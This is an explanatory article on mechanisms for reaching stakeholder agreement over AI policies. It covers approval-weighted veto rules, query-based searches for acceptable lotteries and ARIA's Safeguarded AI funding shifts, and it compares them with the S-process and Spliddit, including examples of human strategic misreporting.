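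The simplest rule permits anything that enough people approve. Dong and colleagues object that the count of approvals can be the same whether objections are scattered and mild or come from a united minority that ranks the option near the bottom. They favor the *approval-weighted veto core*, which lets a group block an option if none of its members approves of it and they all prefer a large enough fraction of the other options to it. The required fraction is 1 minus the ratio of the group's size to the number of people who approve of the option.

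Suppose 60 out of 100 people approve of an option and 20 of the others want to block it. They can block it if all 20 prefer more than two thirds of the listed options to it. If 80 people approve, the 20 objectors must all prefer more than three quarters of the listed options to it. A minority therefore finds it harder to block an option as support for that option grows. An option that fewer than half of the people approve never passes.

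Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five collections of preferences, one of which has 319 cases where people judged four AI answers to an ethical question. In 50 of these cases, majority approval allowed an answer that a minority could have blocked if each group had veto power proportional to its size. In 52 cases, a proportional veto alone allowed an answer that fewer than half of the people approved. The approval-weighted rule avoided both problems, as the researchers had already proved it would. The tests show that these problems arise with real preferences, but not whether the people who lost would have accepted the result.

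The second grid example shows how the consent rule differs from bargaining. Policies P, Q and R are worth (12, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 5) to the operator and the households, and the engineers later discover V, worth (10, 3). If each side approves every policy that is better for it than no agreement, the households block P, the operator blocks R, and both Q and V pass. The operator prefers V and the households prefer Q. A bargaining solution is supposed to settle this dispute (Nash's picks V), but the consent rule leaves it open. A coalition could first use the consent rule to remove the policies that one side can't accept, then bargain over the rest.

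### Finding a lottery that everyone accepts

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) comes closer to bargaining by looking for a lottery over policies that every stakeholder accepts. Each stakeholder's minimum standard, which could be the system already in use or a cautious baseline, plays much the same role as a disagreement point. ARIA funded the work, and Goldberg is a member of ASPAI.

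Stakeholders don't have to write down any utilities. They only answer yes or no to the lotteries that the procedure proposes:

1. Propose a lottery and ask the stakeholders whether they accept it.
2. If a stakeholder refuses, ask it about each policy separately. Then ask about mixtures of a policy it accepts and a policy it rejects, to find the odds at which its answer changes. This reveals every lottery the stakeholder would accept.
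3. Propose a new lottery that respects all the limits found so far, and ask again.
4. Stop when everyone accepts, or when no lottery satisfies all the known limits.

In one example, three stakeholders each reject at least one of three options, and no single option satisfies everyone. All three stakeholders accept a lottery that selects the options with probabilities of 25, 60 and 15 per cent. If no acceptable lottery exists, the procedure proves that none exists, and the developers know that they need better policies instead of more talks.

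The number of questions grows at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders. But when stakeholders far outnumber policies, a randomised version needs to find the exact limits of only a small fraction of them. This would be useful for the OAA, since asking hundreds of groups for complete utility functions would be slow and many answers would be unreliable.

However, the procedure stops at any acceptable lottery and doesn't try to divide the gains fairly. Suppose the operator needs at least 4 and the households need at least 3. Q, a lottery worth (7.5, 3) and another worth (4, 4.33) are all acceptable, and the procedure could return any of them. The operator can also gain by lying. If it rejects everything that gives it less than 7.5, the only lottery left is the one worth (7.5, 3). Choo and colleagues deliberately set strategic answers aside, and Dong and colleagues assume that people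 are truthful.

*Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), a later paper funded through ASPAI, has the looser aim of minimising "aggregated violation distances". This would make it possible to choose a lottery even when none satisfies everybody.

These papers are more useful for the go or no-go decisions in Dalrymple's thesis than for the bargaining solutions. None of them computes Nash's solution or an alternative to it, and none of the other five teams seems to have published a solver either.

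### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA changed the programme while the six teams were working. In late 2025 it dropped a plan to give £18m to a non-profit that would have developed the machine-learning part, and moved the money to tools for mathematical verification. It then made cybersecurity the main application and cancelled a funding round for physical systems such as energy networks. ARIA explained that AI had advanced faster than it had projected. It has since committed £22m to eight cybersecurity projects, more than six times the £3.4m it offered in its 2024 sociotechnical call.

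ARIA left the contracts of its existing tooling teams unchanged, including those of the sociotechnical teams. But the new direction removed the most obvious uses for a bargaining solver. Dalrymple had wanted bargaining solutions to guide the training of AI systems with several objectives, and ARIA cancelled the work to train them. Energy networks would also have supplied real conflicts between stakeholders. There is probably less to bargain over in cybersecurity, because almost everybody who uses a phone wants its software to be secure.

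The second thesis, from May 2026, still includes bargaining, alongside stakeholder deliberation about acceptable risks. Ammann adds that bargaining solutions should work even when information about stakeholders' preferences is incomplete or uncertain, which Nash's original theory doesn't allow for. But she also reports that the call for proposals had closed and that ARIA had allocated all the money for tooling, including this strand, leaving money only for applications.

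ARIA planned a second sociotechnical call, worth £1m, for around late 2026. It doesn't seem to have opened. ARIA's programme page had no mention of it in late 2026, although that doesn't rule out a later announcement. The call would not have paid for a solver, because ARIA intended it for studies of how Safeguarded AI systems affect society.

### The S-process

In his 2023 annex, Dalrymple named a procedure already in use, the S-process, as a rough model for the bargaining mechanism. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses it to recommend grants, many of them to organisations that work on risks to humanity's survival. Much of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. A funding round works roughly as follows:

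1. Organisations apply, and a group of *recommenders* studies the applications.
2. For each applicant, every recommender draws a curve that shows how much good another dollar would do as the grant gets larger.
3. The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much money they would let each one direct.
4. Software simulates how the money would be spent if the funders deferred to the recommenders in this way. It puts each recommender's next dollar where that person's curve is highest.
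5. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their curves. The funders then make final adjustments and decide on the grants.

The funders therefore set the weights, and they can change the result at the end. The procedure has no disagreement point in Nash's sense. A recommender who dislikes the overall result can't veto it, and money that nobody grants stays with the funders.

The fund designed the S-process to favour grants that at least one recommender is excited about over grants that everybody mildly likes. A Nash bargain does nearly the opposite, because it maximises the product of the parties' gains, which is zero if any party gains nothing. One person's enthusiasm is a poor reason to deploy an AI policy that everybody else thinks is dangerous, even though it can be a good reason to fund an unusual charity.

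Recommenders can have a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose two of them direct $50,000 each. Both think that charity X, which needs $50,000, is the best applicant. After X, the first prefers charity Y and the second prefers charity Z. If both are honest, they can share the cost of X and each have $25,000 left. If the first pretends to think little of X, the second pays for all of it and the first has $50,000 for Y. If both pretend, X gets nothing, even though both think it is the best. The discussions should discourage this, and a funder who notices it can stop deferring to that recommender. Nobody seems to have published a measure of how often it happens.

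The applicants describe their plans and budgets but don't submit preferences about how to divide the money. The people the grants are meant to protect, including future generations, take no part.

### Spliddit

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University launched Spliddit in 2014 as a free website for dividing things fairly, including rent, taxi fares and inherited goods. For goods, it came to use the largest Nash product:

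1. One person enters the goods and the names of the participants.
2. Each participant divides 1,000 points among the goods, according to how much they want each one.
3. The program adds up the points that each participant gave to the goods they would receive, and multiplies the participants' totals.
4. It picks the division with the largest product.

A user's complaint helped bring about this rule. He had to share an inheritance with his brothers, and he tried an earlier version of the program with three people and five goods, all of which they valued equally. The program gave one person three goods and the others one each, but he reasonably expected two people to get two goods and the third to get one. The Nash product is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 for the division he expected and 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 for the one he complained about.

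Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the division with the largest product also limits envy. If you prefer another person's goods to your own, you would stop preferring them after the removal of some single item. (The proof assumes that the value of a set of goods is the sum of the values of the goods in it.)

Spliddit sets everyone's fallback at zero and gives all participants the same weight. This rule is simple and usually seems fair, but it may not match what would happen without a deal. For example, an heir who refuses to take part could still have a legal right to a share. The program also has no information about relatives whom nobody entered or goods already taken.

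Participants can gain by lying about their preferences. Suppose Anna and Ben have inherited a piano, a desk and a clock.

| Points | Piano | Desk | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Ben, if honest | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| Ben, if he lies | 600 | 100 | 300 |

If Ben is honest, he gets the piano and Anna gets the desk and the clock. His total is 800 and hers is 500, for a product of 400,000. If he lies, the best division by the reported points also gives him the clock. His true total rises to 900 and Anna's falls to 400, which lowers the product to 360,000.

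Ben needs to know roughly how Anna has divided her points. If he exaggerates further and gives 400 points to the piano and 500 to the clock, he gets only the clock, which is worth 100 to him. That risk probably keeps many users honest when they can't see each other's points, but siblings often know quite well what the others want.

### How an AI policy differs

Spliddit and the S-process have both produced divisions that people could use, so it is practical for small groups to state preferences as numbers and let a program propose a settlement. But neither is a test of bargaining over a high-stakes AI policy, mainly because participants don't have to work out what would happen without a deal. Spliddit sets the value of no deal at zero, and the S-process doesn't need a value for it. Stakeholders in an AI policy would have to estimate the effects of a race or a catastrophe, and Nash's solution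 can change completely depending on those estimates.

The participants are also much easier to satisfy. If Ben gets the piano, Anna can still have the desk, whereas the operator and the households have to live under the same policy. Recommenders share the consequences of their grants, but they were chosen by the funders and are spending somebody else's money on goals they broadly agree about. Rival governments would have more reason to lie about their preferences, and could hire experts to work out which lie would benefit them most.

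Finally, mistakes in these institutions do less lasting harm. Heirs can swap furniture afterwards, and a fund can decline to renew a bad grant. An AI policy could do permanent harm before anyone discovered that the world model was wrong or that a stakeholder had lied. A local electricity network would be a closer test because a shared policy would affect people with different needs. The operator could still return to its old controller if the trial went badly. The funding round for physical systems that ARIA cancelled might have paid for a trial like this.
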